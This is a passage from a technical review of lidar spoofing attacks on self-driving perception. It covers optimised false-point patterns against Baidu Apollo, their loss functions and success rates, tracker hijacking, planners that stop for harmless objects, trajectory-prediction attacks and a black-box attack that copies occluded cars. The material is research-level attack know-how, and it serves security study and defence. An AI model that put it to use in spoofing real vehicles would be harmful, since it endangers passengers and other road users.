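The three equations allow somewhat more than the measured capability. A pattern that covers 8 degrees at 10 metres is 1.4 metres wide. When the shift brings it to 5 metres, it keeps that width and covers 16 degrees, twice the angle the laser could cover. Similarly, the height factor can take any value, but a lidar records points only along its scan lines, so a stretched pattern may contain points where the sensor never measures.

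Sun and colleagues used a similar transformation in 2020 but added stricter constraints. Their version shifts points along the lidar's line of sight, even after a rotation. It then moves each point to the direction of the nearest laser beam and removes any points that exceed the attacker's capability. These corrections make a simulated pattern closer to what a lidar could record, but they don't replace a test with a laser and a moving car.

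### How much of the model is specific to Apollo

Cao and colleagues argued that their method would also apply to other driving systems, since A describes the laser and the lidar and does not depend on the driving software. They also expected other networks to be vulnerable, because their training data would not have included such patterns.

Sun and colleagues adopted the 2019 description of A but pointed out that Φ and ⊕ are specific to Apollo. PointPillars, for example, sorts the points into pillars and stacks them instead, and in 2020 nobody knew whether those steps could be approximated smoothly enough for gradient descent. Sun and colleagues also used the 2019 method to make 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none of them produced a fake car in PointPillars or PointRCNN. *Lidar Perception*, a later page of Apollo's documentation, gives PointPillars as the main detection method, so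 a learned summary of each pillar has replaced the eight hand-made features in Apollo's pre-processing.

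## 2019: The objective function, the search and what it achieved

Once Cao and colleagues could calculate how a laser pattern changes Apollo's input, they needed an objective function, the adversarial loss that the search would minimise. Apollo puts several yes-or-no steps between its network and its list of obstacles, and gradient descent can't optimise through them. Cao and colleagues therefore built their loss from the network scores that those steps depend on.

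### From Apollo's thresholds to a loss

Apollo uses two of the network's scores for each cell to decide whether to report an obstacle. Objectness is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and it has a cut-off of 0.5. Positiveness is a separate confidence score that must average at least 0.1 over a group of cells. According to Apollo's documentation, a group must also contain at least three points.

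Averaging makes the 0.1 cut-off lenient. Four cells with positiveness 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05 average 0.12, so they pass together even though three of them would fail alone. The three-point minimum hardly matters to an attacker with 20 points or more.

The attacker therefore wants both scores to be high in a group of neighbouring cells at the chosen spot. Cao and colleagues wrote this as:

L_adv = Σ (1 − P(i) × O(i)) × G(i)

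The sum runs over all cells i of the grid. P is the positiveness of a cell, O is its objectness, and G is a weight that is largest at the target position and decreases with distance from it. The table shows what three cells would contribute before weighting.

| Positiveness | Objectness | 1 − P × O | Does the cell pass the objectness cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | yes |
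| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.64 | no |

The cell in the middle row has higher scores than the one above it, so it contributes 0.60 to the loss instead of 0.88. The loss only approximates Apollo's rules, however. The cell in the bottom row contributes 0.64, which is a better value than 0.88, but Apollo would discard that cell and keep the one that contributes 0.88. Such cases would be uncommon if the two scores tend to rise together, as they probably do in practice.

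The weight G is a Gaussian mask, which peaks at the target cell and falls off with distance. Cao and colleagues call it a standard Gaussian. If that means a spread of one cell, a cell next to the target has 61% of the target's weight, a cell two steps away 14% and a cell three steps away about 1%. The target and the eight cells around it then carry 78% of the total weight. They form a square about 70 centimetres wide, which is also the width of the laser pattern at five metres. Cells farther out have almost no influence, so the search gains almost nothing by raising the scores of a real car across the street.

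The loss omits some of Apollo's rules. It has no term for the predicted centres, although Apollo groups cells only when their predicted centres agree, and no term for the type of obstacle. Cao and colleagues also noted that the loss targets only detection, and that a later version could directly target a particular driving decision.

The formula uses probabilities, which is a weakness because raw scores had worked much better for Carlini and Wagner. If the network uses the common S-shaped curve to turn raw scores into probabilities, raising both of a cell's raw scores from −5 to −4 lowers the cell's contribution by about 0.0003. Raising both from −1 to 0 lowers it by 0.18, some 600 times as much. The search therefore has very little slope to follow when a pattern is far from fooling Apollo. Cao and colleagues cited Carlini and Wagner on the importance of the objective function but reported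 results for only this one.

### Why the plain search gets stuck

Cao and colleagues first optimised the rotation, the shift and the height factor with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. They call this direct approach "vanilla optimization".

The search often failed, and a plot of the loss against rotation and shift suggested why. The surface has many small bumps and hollows but is nearly flat overall, so no general slope leads to the good positions. If the search takes small steps, it settles in the nearest hollow. Larger steps can get it out, but the local bumps often send it in the wrong direction.

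To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the search can only shift the pattern along a line six metres long. Along most of the line, the loss stays within 0.02 of 0.90, with ripples that repeat every half metre. The loss has one deep dip, to about 0.40 at the 4-metre mark, and within about a metre of that mark the dip's slope is steeper than the slopes of the ripples.

A search that starts at 1 metre and takes small steps moves into the nearest ripple, reaches 0.88 and stops, because every small move would raise the loss. Steps of a metre would be long enough to cross the ripples. But the slope at the current position sets the direction of each step, and far from the dip that slope is due to a ripple, so the step may well lead away from the dip.

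The search by Cao and colleagues falls firmly in the small-step case. The paper's appendix gives a learning rate of 0.0001, which for Adam is roughly the most that a number changes in one step. If the rotation is in radians, as is usual in such software, one step shifts a pattern that is five metres away sideways by at most about half a millimetre. Crossing a single 23-centimetre cell would take more than 400 steps, all in the same direction, so the outcome would depend heavily on where the search begins.

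Image attacks suffer less from this problem because an attacker who can alter every pixel of a photograph has many thousands of numbers to adjust, and when some offer no improvement, others usually do. The search here has only three numbers to adjust. Cao and colleagues blamed these tight constraints for the bad local minima, points where the search stops although the objective function has much lower values elsewhere.

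The interpolation described earlier may also contribute to the noise. Grid values change smoothly while a cell's source position stays between the same four cells, but their slope jumps when that position crosses into the next group of four. Rotating a pattern that covers several cells causes many such jumps.

### Many starting positions

The remedy is to start the search in many places and keep the best result. In the one-dimensional example, six searches could start at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 metres. Four would end in ripples at about 0.88. The other two, from 3.5 and 4.5 metres, would start on the sides of the dip and reach about 0.40.

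Cao and colleagues did the same in two dimensions. They worked out which rotations and shifts would put the pattern in the target area, then took n evenly spaced values of each and ran Adam from every combination, for n² runs in total. The height factor started at 1 in every run, so only Adam adjusted it.

The rotations could move the pattern up to two metres to either side of the target, which is about 23 degrees at a distance of five metres. The appendix limits the shift to 12.5 but gives no unit. If the unit is grid cells, the pattern could move up to 2.9 metres nearer or farther, which fits the evaluation's goal of an obstacle between 2 and 8 metres ahead.

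For Carlini and Wagner, using several starting points had been an extra precaution. In the lidar attack, it more than doubled the success rate.

Cao and colleagues compared Adam alone with Adam plus sampling but didn't report sampling without Adam, so their results don't show how much the gradients add to trying many positions. This affects how much an attacker has to know, since only the gradients require the network's weights. With three numbers to set, an attacker might have found some of the same patterns just by running the software and reading its scores.

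### Success on 300 scans

For the evaluation, Cao and colleagues took 300 scans from the 30-second Sunnyvale recording and searched for a separate pattern for each one. Each pattern was meant to make the car detect a false obstacle whose rear end lay 2 to 8 metres from the front of the car.

Adam alone succeeded in 18.9% of attempts on average, and the version with sampling in 43.3%. Attacks with more points succeeded more often. The well-known success rate of about 75% is for the strongest attack in the study, which used sampling and 60 points, the most that the laser had produced reliably. If the 43.3% average gives equal weight to the attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, those with 20 and 40 points succeeded about 27% of the time on average.

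Sampling more than doubled the success rate by any of the published figures, though the figures don't quite agree. The paper's introduction and the project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, give an average of 30% for the plain search instead of 18.9%. Both compare it with the 75%, so the 30% probably refers to 60 points as well. The paper also reports that sampling improved the success rate by a factor of 2.65, but 43.3 divided by 18.9 is about 2.3, and 75 divided by 30 is 2.5. The 2.65 could be an average of the separate gains for 20, 40 and 60 points, though the paper doesn't describe it that way.

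It is harder to judge how far the 75% applies beyond this recording. The lidar made about ten scans a second, so the 30-second recording contains roughly 300 scans, and the sample must include nearly all of them. Neighbouring scans show almost the same scene, so the test covers far fewer than 300 independent situations, all from one drive in one town. A different road surface, a parked car in the target area or a steep hill might raise or lower the figure.

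Apollo classified the fake obstacle as a vehicle in every successful attack, although Cao and colleagues hadn't aimed for this. Apollo chooses between four labels (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and unknown) by adding up the class probabilities over the cells of the group. A search that didn't favour any label might have been expected to produce at least a few "unknown" objects. The patterns evidently resembled something the network had learned to classify as a vehicle, even though they had only a few per cent of the points that a real car returns at that distance.

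### Later scans and fresh recordings

The search fits a pattern to one scan, which the attacker has to know in advance. An attacker could record a place on the road beforehand, but the victim's car would never pass through exactly the same position, and its surroundings would have changed a little. The laser would not reproduce the pattern exactly either. Cao and colleagues tested both kinds of variation.

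To test whether the false points still worked as the scene changed, the researchers added the points from each successful search to the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving. With 60 points, the fake obstacle appeared in more than 75% of these later scans on average. Patterns with fewer points generally worked less often.

This percentage excludes the scans for which the search failed. The search found a working pattern for about 75% of scans, and those patterns worked about 75% of the time in later scans, so the overall success rate was about 56%. An attacker who can choose the place in advance would choose one where the search had succeeded, so the 75% rate in later scans is the relevant one for that attacker.

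Cao and colleagues concluded that the attack was highly robust. A year later, Sun and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, cited the same test as evidence of a limitation, because the success rate kept dropping as the scene changed. Both descriptions fit the data. The pattern usually kept working for another second and a half, so the car did not have to be in one exact position. But the test did not show whether the pattern would work on a different street, and the search did not prepare it for one. Athalye and colleagues had made their printed turtle robust by averaging the objective over many viewpoints during the search. The lidar attack used a single scan at a time, so any robustness it had was a by-product.

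To test how the laser's imprecision affected the attack, Cao and colleagues recorded the original pattern five more times in the laboratory. They applied the rotation, shift and height factor that the search had found for the first recording to each new one, then added the result to the same road scan. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time with 20 points, 82% with 40 and 90% with 60. The success rate did not consistently rise with the number of points, and the differences may be due to chance.

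The search adjusts only three numbers, which set the position and height of the whole pattern. The patterns it finds therefore can't depend on the exact place of each point as strongly as they could if the search moved every point separately. This restriction made good patterns hard to find, but it may also have made them less fragile, which would help an attacker. However, all the recordings came from the same indoor equipment. They show how much the pattern varies between laboratory recordings but don't show how it would vary with a moving target.

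### Road echoes inside the fake obstacle

Cao and colleagues then looked at which points Apollo had assigned to the fake obstacles. One attack used 20 false points, but the obstacle Apollo reported contained 283. The other 263 were real echoes from the road surface.

According to Apollo's documentation, once the software has accepted a group of cells, it collects the points in those cells and removes any more than half a metre above the object's predicted height. It has no matching rule for points that are too low, so road echoes in an accepted cell could become part of the obstacle. The box that Apollo draws around the points can therefore be much larger than the laser pattern.

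This collecting happens after the network outputs its scores, so the final count of 283 can't explain why the network accepted the pattern. But the road echoes also affect the network's input, because they share cells with the false points. For example, one cell might contain 30 road echoes at a height of zero and one false point that the attacker adds at 1.5 metres, while another contains 31 echoes spread evenly over the back of a van, from the road up to 1.5 metres.

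| Feature | Road plus one false point | Back of a van |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 31 | 31 |
| Greatest height (m) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean height (m) | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Two of the three figures are identical. The attacker can't produce that many points, but points from the road make up the number, and a single false point sets the maximum height. The mean height still differs greatly, so a network could in principle learn to tell the cells apart, but Apollo's network evidently didn't give that difference enough weight in the successful attacks.

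When Sun and colleagues later ran the 2019 search against Apollo 5.0, it tended to move the patterns slightly upwards, as one would expect if height is the feature the false points must contribute. It also separated the false points from their surroundings, which made the patterns easier for a defence to recognise.

Cao and colleagues attributed the attack's success partly to the loss of height information. They proposed two changes to the driving software but tested neither. The software could remove ground echoes before computing the features, so that false points would have to pass for an obstacle by themselves. Or it could keep more height information, either by adding features to the grid or by not flattening the point cloud at all.

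A ground filter would have helped against the attack with 20 points, at least until an attacker repeated the search with the filter included. But a filter that removes too much can also delete a kerb or a low object on the road. It is less clear whether keeping more height information would help. Patterns made for Apollo didn't transfer to PointPillars or PointRCNN, neither of which relies on Apollo's hand-made features. This is consistent with flattening being the cause of the weakness, but patterns fitted to one network might fail on a very different one for other reasons.

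### What adding points by computer leaves untested

Cao and colleagues obtained all of these detection results by adding the false points to recorded scans by computer. They said this doesn't show how the attack would perform in the real world, and that attacking a moving car would require keeping the laser aimed at its lidar with high precision.

The altered scans combined data from two different sensors. Cao and colleagues had measured what their laser could do to a VLP-16, but the road recording came from an HDL-64E. They argued that the two sensors work on the same principle and that attacks on one would extend to the other. This is plausible, but they reported no false points recorded by an HDL-64E.

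Cao and colleagues also never used the laser to produce the patterns that the search found, and it may have been unable to produce a few of them. Even for the five repeat recordings, they used the original pattern and again moved and stretched it by calculation afterwards.

The altered scans also keep the real echoes that a single-echo lidar would have lost behind the false points. Sun and colleagues later merged their patterns with the recorded scans "according to the physics of LiDAR", but still described their tests with a real laser as preliminary because their equipment was limited.

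*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), criticised earlier studies for considering only the VLP-16 and for "assuming unvalidated attack capabilities". The criticism applies only partly to Cao and colleagues, who had measured the number and spread of their points on a real sensor but hadn't validated that they could produce a chosen pattern of points in the sensor of a moving car. Their simulations of braking and of a car stuck at a traffic light also used scans to which a computer had added the points.

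## 2019 to 2024: From a fake object to a braking decision

A detector processes each scan separately, so a fake object in one scan may be gone from the next, a tenth of a second later. Before a car brakes for the object, the tracker has to track it across scans, the prediction module has to predict its path, and the planner has to rule out driving round it. Cao and colleagues ran their altered scans through these steps in a simulator. Other researchers then studied the later steps directly and found that a planner may stop the car even when the car's lane is empty.

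### How a tracker confirms an object

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design. Each tracked object has its own Kalman filter, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. When a new scan or camera frame arrives, the filter first predicts where the object should be by now. The tracker then picks the detection whose box best overlaps the predicted one, and the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

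new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

The weight K lies between 0 and 1, so a single bad detection moves the track only part of the way towards the reported position. K is smaller if the engineers have set the filter to treat detections as noisy. Suppose a lidar makes ten scans a second and the tracker places a van 20 metres ahead, closing at 10 metres per second. The filter predicts 19 metres for the next scan. If the detector reports 19.4 metres and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 19.2 metres, and the filter also slightly lowers its estimate of the closing speed.

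The tracker also needs rules for objects that appear and disappear. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to start a track after a fifth of a second of constant detections and delete it after two seconds without a match. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, this means 6 and 60 frames, though real systems usually use smaller numbers. For a lidar that makes ten scans a second, it would mean 2 and 20 scans.

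These rules filter out brief errors, but they can also make a fake object persist. Cao and colleagues' patterns of 60 points kept working in about three out of four later scans, so two detections in a row would come quickly. If the scans succeeded independently, any given six in a row would all succeed only 18% of the time. Once the track exists, it continues through scans in which the detector misses the fake object, so the planner receives a steady obstacle instead of a flickering one.

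The fake object's estimated speed also matters. If the false points stay five metres ahead of a moving car, the object appears to be driving ahead at the car's own speed. To look stationary, it has to get closer with each scan.

### From a track to a decision

The prediction module extends each track into the future, so a track well to the side of the car can cause braking if its estimated speed would carry it into the car's path. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe prediction as a step that can amplify detection errors.

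The planner then has to respond. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) divides it into three layers. The first picks a route on the map, the second makes decisions such as stopping or changing lanes, and the third turns each decision into an exact path. In industry-grade systems of the time, the second layer generally consisted of hand-written rules, because engineers found learned planners hard to debug and hard to hold to safety requirements. Researchers can therefore often trace an unnecessary stop to a single threshold in those rules.

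Apollo requires a minimum distance for overtaking, which depends on the obstacle's relative speed, and 15 metres by default for passing a stationary obstacle. In their 2019 attack, Cao and colleagues aimed to place fake obstacles 2 to 8 metres ahead, too close for either manoeuvre, so Apollo could only stop.

### Two simulations in Apollo

Cao and colleagues tested two situations in Apollo 3.0 using Sim-control, Apollo's own simulator, which replays recorded sensor data and shows the resulting driving decisions. They fed it a continuous series of scans built from attacks that had already fooled the detector.

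In the first simulation, a fake obstacle appeared just ahead of a moving car. Apollo braked, and the car went from 43 km/h to zero within a second. In the second simulation, the car was waiting at a red light with a fake obstacle in front of it. When the light turned green, the car did not move.

Sim-control has no physics engine, so the simulated car follows the planner's commands exactly. Stopping from 43 km/h (11.9 m/s) in one second takes a deceleration of about 1.2 g, which is more than ordinary tyres usually allow. At that rate, the simulated car would stop in about 6 metres. A real car making an emergency stop at 0.8 g would need about 1.5 seconds and 9 metres, so it would drive through the place where the fake obstacle seemed to be. The replay can't show what Apollo would do then, because the recorded scans don't change when the simulated car brakes.

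The first simulation is therefore good evidence that Apollo 3.0 decides to stop once its perception software reports the fake obstacle. It doesn't show how hard a real car would brake or whether anyone would be hurt. It also doesn't show how often an attack would lead to that decision, because Cao and colleagues used only successful attacks. They left tests on real vehicles to future work, and such tests followed in 2025 and 2026.

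The missing physics matters much less for the waiting car, because a stationary car needs no grip. The scene around it also changes little, and an attacker can continue indefinitely. Cao and colleagues wrote that the car could be permanently "frozen". That is an extrapolation, because the demonstrations used a recording of only 30 seconds, according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*. However, the 15-metre rule would apply for as long as the fake obstacle remained.

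### Hijacking an existing track

Jia and colleagues studied camera systems, where earlier attacks had mostly tried to make a detector miss a real object. Such attacks are much less useful against a system with a tracker, which keeps an object's track for up to 60 frames after the last detection. To be sure of removing the track, an attacker would have to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues took this to require a success rate of over 98% per frame, which is probably too low. If the outcome of each frame is independent, a rate of 98.3% produces 60 successes in a row only about 36% of the time.

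Their alternative, tracker hijacking, exploits the way the filter follows detections. For a few frames, a pattern on the back of a car makes the detector lose the car's true box and report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the displaced box to the existing track, and the filter gives the track a sideways speed. The attacker wants the largest displacement that the tracker will still accept:

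maximise M(d + δ, track) subject to M ≤ λ and overlap(d + δ, patch) ≥ γ

Here d is the true box and δ is the displacement. M is the mismatch between the displaced box and the track, and λ is the largest mismatch at which the tracker still treats them as the same object. The last condition keeps the false box at least partly over the printed pattern, or patch, because a patch affects the detector most strongly nearby.

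When the attack ends, the detector again reports the car in its true place, but the track has moved too far away to match it. The tracker treats the real car as a new object, which takes 6 frames to confirm, and lets the old track drift on for up to 60 frames. At a false sideways speed of 1.5 metres per second, for example, the old track would move three metres in that time, about the width of a lane. A parked car could appear to pull out in front of the victim. A car ahead could instead appear to leave the lane, and the real one would be missing from the tracker's output for a fifth of a second.

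Jia and colleagues took 100 random clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset and picked ten that suited each case. They digitally altered the video frames to fool the detector YOLOv3. A hijack took two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, almost every attempt succeeded, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only erased the car. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of attempts, depending on the filter's noise setting. Moving a parked car into the lane generally took fewer frames than moving a car out of it, because the false motion differed more from the motion the tracker had already recorded.

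Jia and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the real car no longer matched any existing track after the attack. Their experiment had no planner, so the emergency stop they describe is a plausible consequence that they did not observe. They tested only camera images. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still listed hijacking a track with false lidar points as an underexplored attack.

### Planners that stop for harmless objects

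Wan and colleagues tested whether a planner would stop unnecessarily even if the detector and the tracker made no mistakes. They gave planners the true positions of objects and used a program, PlanFuzz, to search for harmless arrangements that stopped the car. They defined "harmless" by ordinary driving norms. For example, a stationary object entirely outside the lane should not keep a car from driving along that lane.

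Apollo 5.0 broke this rule because of a safety margin. To decide whether a lane is blocked, it measures the free width between the objects on either side and subtracts a buffer of 0.4 metres for each. If the objects stand right at the edges of a 2.7-metre lane, a minimum width for urban roads, the result is

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the software treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops and doesn't start again. Autoware had a similar rule with a 1.2-metre buffer, so its cars could get stuck on wider roads too.

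Knowing only whether the car stopped or drove on was not enough to guide PlanFuzz's search, so the tool also used the planner's code to measure how close the planner was to deciding to stop. In the example above, the car drives on whether the objects are 3 or 3.3 metres apart, but objects 3 metres apart come closer to blocking the lane. With this measure, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

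PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently. Wan and colleagues attributed eight to overcautious rules and one to a probable programming error. They ran three of the cases more than ten times each in a simulator with the complete driving software.

| Software | Situation | Harmless object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | Empty single-lane road | Cardboard boxes outside the lane | The car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there after 30 minutes |
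| Apollo | Empty crossroads with stop signs | Two parked bicycles off the road | The car never left the stop line |
| Apollo | Lane change into an empty lane | A car following close behind | The car gave up the lane change |

They also drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5-metre-wide lane they had marked out in a car park. A person drove for safety, and Autoware processed the recorded data without controlling the car. It detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This confirms the stopping decision with real sensor data.

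Such stops also seem to happen without an attacker. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. They suspected the planner, because the car's display showed its surroundings correctly, but there was no official explanation.

Smaller buffers would prevent some of these stops, but the car would then pass closer to real obstacles. Wan and colleagues suggested adjusting the buffer to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room, but left the design to future work.

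Given these results, a lidar attack may not need to place a fake object directly in front of the car. False points at the edge of the lane might be enough if the planner already stops for objects there. Wan and colleagues mention sensor spoofing as a possible way to trigger such flaws, but they tested only ordinary objects.

### A parked car that seems to pull out

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used an error in detection to cause an error in prediction. Small objects near a parked car add points to the lidar scan, and these points shift or turn the box that the detector draws around the car. The prediction module then forecasts that the parked car will drive into the self-driving car's path.

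The timing of the error matters a great deal. Lou and colleagues tested two prediction networks, each of which uses an object's last five recorded states. Without an attack, the predicted path of the parked car was on average 6.3 metres from the victim's planned path. An error in the latest state cut this to 2.7 metres for one network and 3.9 metres for the other, while errors in older states had much less effect. They therefore aimed for an error at a single point on the victim's route:

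minimise E[‖Y − P‖ + R(δ)]

Here δ is the error in the parked car's position and heading at that point. Y is the path the network then predicts for the parked car, and P is the victim's planned path. E is the average over a range of speeds at which the victim might approach, much as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over viewpoints. The penalty R is small if δ resembles an error that real objects could cause. A second stage searched for object positions that would produce an error close to δ.

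On 100 scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 63%, which is the share of cases in which the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim's planned path. The name is misleading because no car hit anything. A more informative result is the effect on the planner in a smaller search, limited to 100 trial runs of the driving software per scene, where more than half of 400 planned paths changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

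Lou and colleagues then drove a test car past a real parked car with two A3-sized sheets of cardboard beside it. They counted a trial as a success if the planned path moved by more than a metre on average. At 5 and 10 km/h, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while randomly placed cardboard failed in all ten. When the test car drove a metre to either side of the expected line, the attack succeeded in only five of ten trials. As in Wan and colleagues' car park, the driving software processed the recorded data afterwards, so the test car didn't brake by itself. An emergency stop at these speeds would also be much less dangerous than one at 43 km/h, because a car braking at 0.8 g from 10 km/h stops in about half a metre.

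Zhang and colleagues object that the attack might not work on a complete driving system. They argue that Apollo would make no prediction for a parked car, because it smooths an object's path before prediction and may skip prediction if the object isn't moving fast enough. They base this on Apollo's design and don't report testing the attack. The outcome may depend on whether the shifting box makes the parked car appear to move. If the box jumps by a metre in half a second, the car appears to move at 2 metres per second, but smoothing would reduce that figure.

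Lou and colleagues' own defence also relies on what a parked car can plausibly do. Their attack often makes the detected car turn round from one frame to the next, which no real car can do. They set a limit on how far a car can turn between two frames:

largest turn = v × Δt × tan(θ) / L

The limit depends on the car's speed v, the time between frames Δt, the maximum steering angle θ and the distance L between the axles. With Lou and colleagues' settings, a car moving at 1 metre per second can turn by at most 18 degrees in half a second, and a stationary car can't turn at all. The check caught 178 of 400 attacks, and replacing the implausible values lowered the "collision rate" from 40% to 25%. A different defence, which runs the detector five times with random variations, lowered it from 40% to 18% but required much more computing.

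## 2020: Why sixty points can pass for a car

A fake object can only make a car brake if a detector reports it, and in 2019 Cao and colleagues had shown this for a single detector. The 20 optimised patterns that Sun and colleagues made for Apollo 5.0 all failed on PointPillars and PointRCNN. On that evidence, the weakness might have been a quirk of Apollo's hand-made features. (No successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, but an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses could hardly rely on that.)

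Sun and colleagues were puzzled that Apollo had detected a car from only 60 points, 3% of the roughly 2,000 that a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns in the KITTI recordings. They suspected that Apollo had failed to learn some general fact about how lidars work. Other detectors might have the same gap, and a pattern of points that exploited it directly would not have to be fitted to any particular network.

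### Real cars with sixty points

Two kinds of real car return very few points: distant ones and partly hidden ones.

The effect of distance follows from geometry. A lidar fires its pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between neighbouring pulses widen in proportion to the distance, both sideways and vertically. A car twice as far away therefore returns about a quarter as many points:

n₂ = n₁ × (d₁ / d₂)²

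Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of points at distances d₁ and d₂. If a car returns 2,000 points at 6 metres, it returns 60 at 6 × √(2,000 / 60), or about 35 metres. So 60 false points at 6 metres are as sparse for a car-sized object as the echoes from a real car about 35 metres away.

*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) counted the lidar points on the labelled cars in the KITTI dataset. The average was 2,040 for cars 5 to 10 metres away, 73 at 35 to 40 metres and 51 at 40 to 45 metres. A car with 60 points is therefore typically about 40 metres away.

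A detector that ignored such cars would miss much of the traffic ahead. It would also miss a car behind a van when the lidar may detect only one corner of it. Detectors learn from labelled examples to draw a box around the whole car, whichever part is visible. Sixty points can therefore be a good reason to report a car if it is far away or partly hidden. A car 6 metres away on an open road is neither, so it should return about 2,000 points.

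Sun and colleagues tested whether detectors account for this. They picked 100 KITTI scans that each contained a partly hidden car and recorded the confidence scores that Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN gave it. Then they moved the car's points to 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor, with nothing in between, and ran the detectors again. They did the same with 100 cars more than 30 metres away.

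All three detectors reported every moved car. The confidence score changed by less than 10% for 99.5% of the hidden cars, and by less than 7.5% for 99.5% of the distant ones. If the missing van and the wrong distance had affected the detectors, but the thresholds were too low to reject the cars, the scores would still have dropped. They hardly changed, so these anomalies seem to have had almost no effect.

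Sun and colleagues attribute this to how the networks work. Convolution, the operation at the core of most of these detectors, combines information from neighbouring places. A van and the car it hides can be many metres apart on the road, so the network learns to recognise the car from the car's points and never connects the gap in them with the van. The insensitivity to distance is partly deliberate, because a detector should recognise a car wherever it stands. PointRCNN measures each candidate object's points from the centre of that object's box. Apollo 5.0 uses six features per cell, none of which gives the cell's location, whereas the eight documented features described earlier include each cell's direction and distance.

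*What You See is What You Get* (2019) had already criticised lidar detectors for a closely related omission. An echo from 40 metres away also shows that the beam's path to that point was empty, but networks that treat the points as an ordinary three-dimensional shape discard that information. The paper added a map of the visible space to the network's input to improve ordinary detection.

### An attack without access to the network

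If detectors accept the points of a partly hidden car anywhere, an attacker can copy those points instead of searching for a pattern. Sun and colleagues could by then place up to 200 false points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 17 degrees at 6 metres, so the points of a distant car moved forward to that range would be few enough but too widely spread. The points of a partly hidden car can meet both limits. One example from the KITTI dataset had 38 points, spanned less than 5 degrees at 6 metres and fooled all three detectors.

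The researchers collected 100 views of partly hidden cars from KITTI, each with 5 to 200 points, and made another 100 by simulating lidar scans of a computer model of a car. For their black-box attack, they digitally inserted these views 5 to 8 metres ahead in KITTI's 14,999 scans, keeping to the directions in which the lidar fires and to the limits of their laser.

The paper's abstract gives a mean success rate of "around 80%" without specifying the number of points. In the detailed results, the rate passes 80% on all three detectors once the attacker has more than 60 points, and levels off at around 85% from 80 points. An 80% rate therefore corresponds to an attacker with about 60 points, as in Cao and colleagues' work, not all 200. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of more than 95% for the 200-point limit, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau at 85%. The mean in the abstract probably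 covers patterns of all sizes, including very small ones that often fail.

In 2019, Cao and colleagues had succeeded about 75% of the time with 60 points and full knowledge of Apollo 2.5. The 2020 work used different software and recordings, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a copied car evidently worked about as well as an optimised pattern. The 2019 search could only move and stretch one recorded pattern, which may have limited its success.

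Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), a team that included two of the same researchers, got similar results in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They rebuilt the attack and tried it on PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR, another bird's-eye-view detector. With 60 points or more, it succeeded consistently on all three.

The explanation fits Apollo 5.0 less well than the other two detectors. The unoptimised laser patterns that Sun and colleagues tried mostly failed against PointPillars and PointRCNN but often worked on Apollo 5.0. Apollo evidently classified some clusters as cars even though they didn't resemble a hidden car, so its errors can't all come from ignoring occlusion.

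Sun and colleagues also used the laser to produce two of the simulated car views, which Cao and colleagues had never done with their optimised patterns. One view had 140 points and the other 47. Sun and colleagues then added the recorded points to KITTI scans by computer, and the attack succeeded in 87.7% of attempts on Apollo 5.0, 98.1% on PointPillars and 74.9% on PointRCNN. Two patterns recorded in a laboratory are a small sample, and the equipment could place points only to within about 10 centimetres. This imprecision may not matter much, because when the team distorted patterns of 60 to 70 points by about 10 centimetres on average, the success rate was still around 70%.

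### Training does not fix it

An obvious remedy is to train the network on fakes labelled as empty road. Sun and colleagues made 100 new patterns of 60 points, put two into every KITTI training scan where nothing blocked them from the sensor, and retrained two of the detectors. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN.

The gain was modest, and both detectors lost more than 10% of their accuracy on the cars that KITTI rates as hard, which are mostly hidden or cut off at the edge of the view. The networks seem to have become less likely to report any sparse car. If they had learned when a sparse car is plausible, they would have rejected the fakes and still detected the hidden cars.

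Two defences from image recognition also failed on Apollo 5.0. One left the fake cars in place, and the other removed them but made the detector miss real objects.

Sun and colleagues saved versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN at several stages of training on ordinary data and attacked each one. The attack succeeded more often against the more accurate versions. They took this as further evidence that the networks never learn about occlusion, since a network that gets better at recognising sparse real cars will also get better at recognising sparse fake ones. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) later pointed to a common training method that pastes recorded cars into other scenes without checking whether anything there would hide them.

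### CARLO: looking for pulses that pass through

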